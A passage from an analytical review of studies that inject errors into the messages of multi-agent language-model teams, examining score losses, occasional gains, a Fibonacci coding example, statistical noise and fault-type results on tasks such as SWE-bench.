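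Most of the loss may come from MetaGPT, a chain-structured team that the later version added. The 2024 version averaged only Camel, MAD and AgentVerse, whose average grade fell from 70.82 to 65.12 under rewritten instructions. If those three teams' grades were the same in both versions, MetaGPT's grade must have fallen from about 72 to about 39.

This would fit the coding results. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o chains fell from 82.60% to 27.91% on HumanEval under rewritten instructions, while teams with a leader or judge fell only from 84.76% to 76.83%. Translation teams seem to tolerate a faulty agent when another agent can offer a better version, but there is little reason to expect this of a chain. MetaGPT's separate translation grades would show whether the calculation is right.

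### When injected errors raise the score

Scores were higher with injected errors than without them in 10 of 36 comparisons, which cover 18 combinations of team and task, each tested with two models. The largest relative gain was 12.1%, for MAD in text evaluation. This matches a rise from 33 to 37 correct verdicts out of 80, or 5 percentage points.

Huang and colleagues propose two explanations, double checking and divergent thinking. Double checking is the extra correction already described for coding teams, which can repair an older mistake along with the injected one. Divergent thinking applies to MAD, whose debaters run on the same model and can get stuck repeating themselves. An injected error gives them a strange new claim, which might push them to consider other answers.

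#### The double-checking example

The published example of double checking comes from the coding experiments and is less convincing than it first appears. A Camel team had to write a function that returns a chosen number from the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, ...), in which each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The function had separate rules for the first two positions and a loop for the rest.

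The coder's original code wrongly returned 0 for the first position. AutoInject replaced the rule for the second position with one that returned 2 for the third position. The coder's corrected code returned 1 for both the first and second positions. The table shows what each version returns, assuming the coder left the loop unchanged.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct number | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
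| Coder's first version | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| With the injected rule | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The loop was also wrong, because it returned the number from one position earlier. The published correction shows only the two rules, so the coder may also have repaired the loop. If not, the corrected function would fail from the third position onward, returning 34 instead of 55 for the tenth. The injected rule had happened to give the right number for the third position. The team would then have fixed a real mistake without solving the problem, and its accuracy would not have risen.

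Double checking could still help on other problems, but showing that would require logs where the extra correction turned a failure into a success.

#### Evidence for divergent thinking

MAD's coding results give little support to the idea that errors improve a debate. The team scored below its clean result at all eight levels of semantic errors. It did better with syntactic errors, but errors such as a missing bracket seem unlikely to prompt new ideas.

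An injected error could also help a debate in a simpler way. If it makes one debater's answer obviously bad, the judge may choose the other debater's answer more often. That would raise the score if the undamaged debater was right more often when the two disagreed, even if the agents' reasoning became no more varied.

Replacing the corrupted message with an uninformative one would help to separate these explanations. Bu and colleagues tried this in their arithmetic chains, where all the later agents could see the original problem. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with a one-line placeholder as with the faulty message, but 19 points lower with meaningless filler as long as that message. A test with only one kind of replacement could therefore lead to the wrong conclusion.

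#### Chance and selection

Noise can explain most of the gains. GPT-3.5 coding teams all lost accuracy at AutoInject's default rates, so the 10 gains came from the other 30 comparisons. If injected errors made no difference in those comparisons, about half would show a gain by chance. If errors caused a true loss of 3 points and each comparison had a standard error of 7 points, about a third would still show a gain, so the observed pattern could occur even if errors helped no team.

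MAD's four extra correct verdicts are, on their own, as weak as evidence as MetaGPT's four extra solved coding problems. A net gain of four could mean that ten verdicts became right and six became wrong. If so, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 45% of the time.

Chance is an even better explanation because MAD's 5-point gain was the largest in eight text-evaluation comparisons, which covered four teams and two models. If 16 verdicts changed in each comparison, the standard error would be about 5 points, and the largest of eight purely random differences would average about 7 points, which is more than MAD gained.

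The 2024 version also contains a likely misprint in its examples of gains. It gives the same rise, from 43.8% to 49.5%, for both Camel in text evaluation and AgentVerse in translation. The average translation grade was about 69, so 43.8 would be surprisingly low for AgentVerse. A text evaluation score of 49.5% is also impossible with 80 verdicts, since 39 correct would be 48.75% and 40 would be 50%.

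Comparing one clean run with one corrupted run is unreliable even at temperature zero. When Bu and colleagues reran some of their tests at that setting, up to 4 answers in 120 changed. Repeating the clean and corrupted runs several times would show how much of MAD's gain comes from such changes. Testing the same error on a larger set of new questions would show whether the gain extends beyond these 80.

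### Error rates outside small coding problems

Huang and colleagues varied the two error rates only for coding, as described in "Corrupting a set share of messages in coding teams". The other three tasks have results with and without faults, but none at error rates in between. A graded translation score might fall in a nearly straight line as more sentences become wrong, because each error lowers it slightly. In mathematics, one wrong step can ruin an answer, so the curve might flatten as it does in coding. There is little evidence yet for either prediction.

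No known experiment from 2025 or 2026 varies the message error rate for mathematics, translation or changes to a whole software repository. One may well exist, because the field is growing quickly and papers describe such tests in many ways.

The closest mathematics experiments do not vary the amount of injected error or the number of faulty agents. Alavi and colleagues changed the amount of punctuation noise in the question, which every agent reads. Zheng and colleagues give results for arithmetic and safety questions with six of seven agents intended to be faulty, as described in "Tests of whether agent teams exceed the one-third limit". Bu and colleagues used one fixed error and warn that their experiment does not test increasing severity.

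Bu and colleagues kept the injected error the same and varied how much of the original problem the later agents could read, replacing between none and all of its words with blanks. The faulty Qwen3-14B chain scored 22% of what the clean chain scored with the full problem when every word was hidden, and 69% when every word was visible. Accuracy never fell on any of the four models as more words became visible. The experiment shows how accuracy changes with the information available for repair, but not how it changes with the amount of error.

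*Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap* (2025) tests coding teams by rewording tasks without changing their meaning. It traces failures to planners that leave out details and coders that then misread complicated logic. Giving the team several versions of the prompt and adding an agent to monitor the hand-off fixed 40.0% to 88.9% of the identified failures. These failures occurred without any injected errors, so a baseline score on one wording of a task may already overstate a coding team's reliability.

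Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing repository-scale coding under message faults, although they did not vary the share of messages affected. Their software tasks come from SWE-bench, in which agents repair problems in real software projects. The table shows how often their Flat team, the chain with a second path for evidence, failed when a fault damaged the evidence message.

| Failure rate | Falsified evidence | Partly missing evidence |
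|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 99.6% | 53.0% |
| Discussion forum | 66.7% | 97.7% |
| Office work | 33.3% | 100% |
| Software repair | 3.1% | 100% |

Which task failed most often depended on the type of fault. Software repair had by far the lowest failure rate of these four tasks when the evidence was false, but it failed every time when part of the evidence was missing. Shopping had the highest failure rate with false evidence and the lowest with missing evidence.

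Some of this difference comes from the stricter scoring of the forum, office and software tasks, where missing evidence can make a result count as a failure. In shopping, an agent may already have completed the purchase or other action before the fault changes the evidence used to accept it. A useful sweep of fault levels in repository-scale coding would therefore need to plot separate curves for false and missing evidence, and record both whether the repaired software works and whether the team delivered the required evidence.
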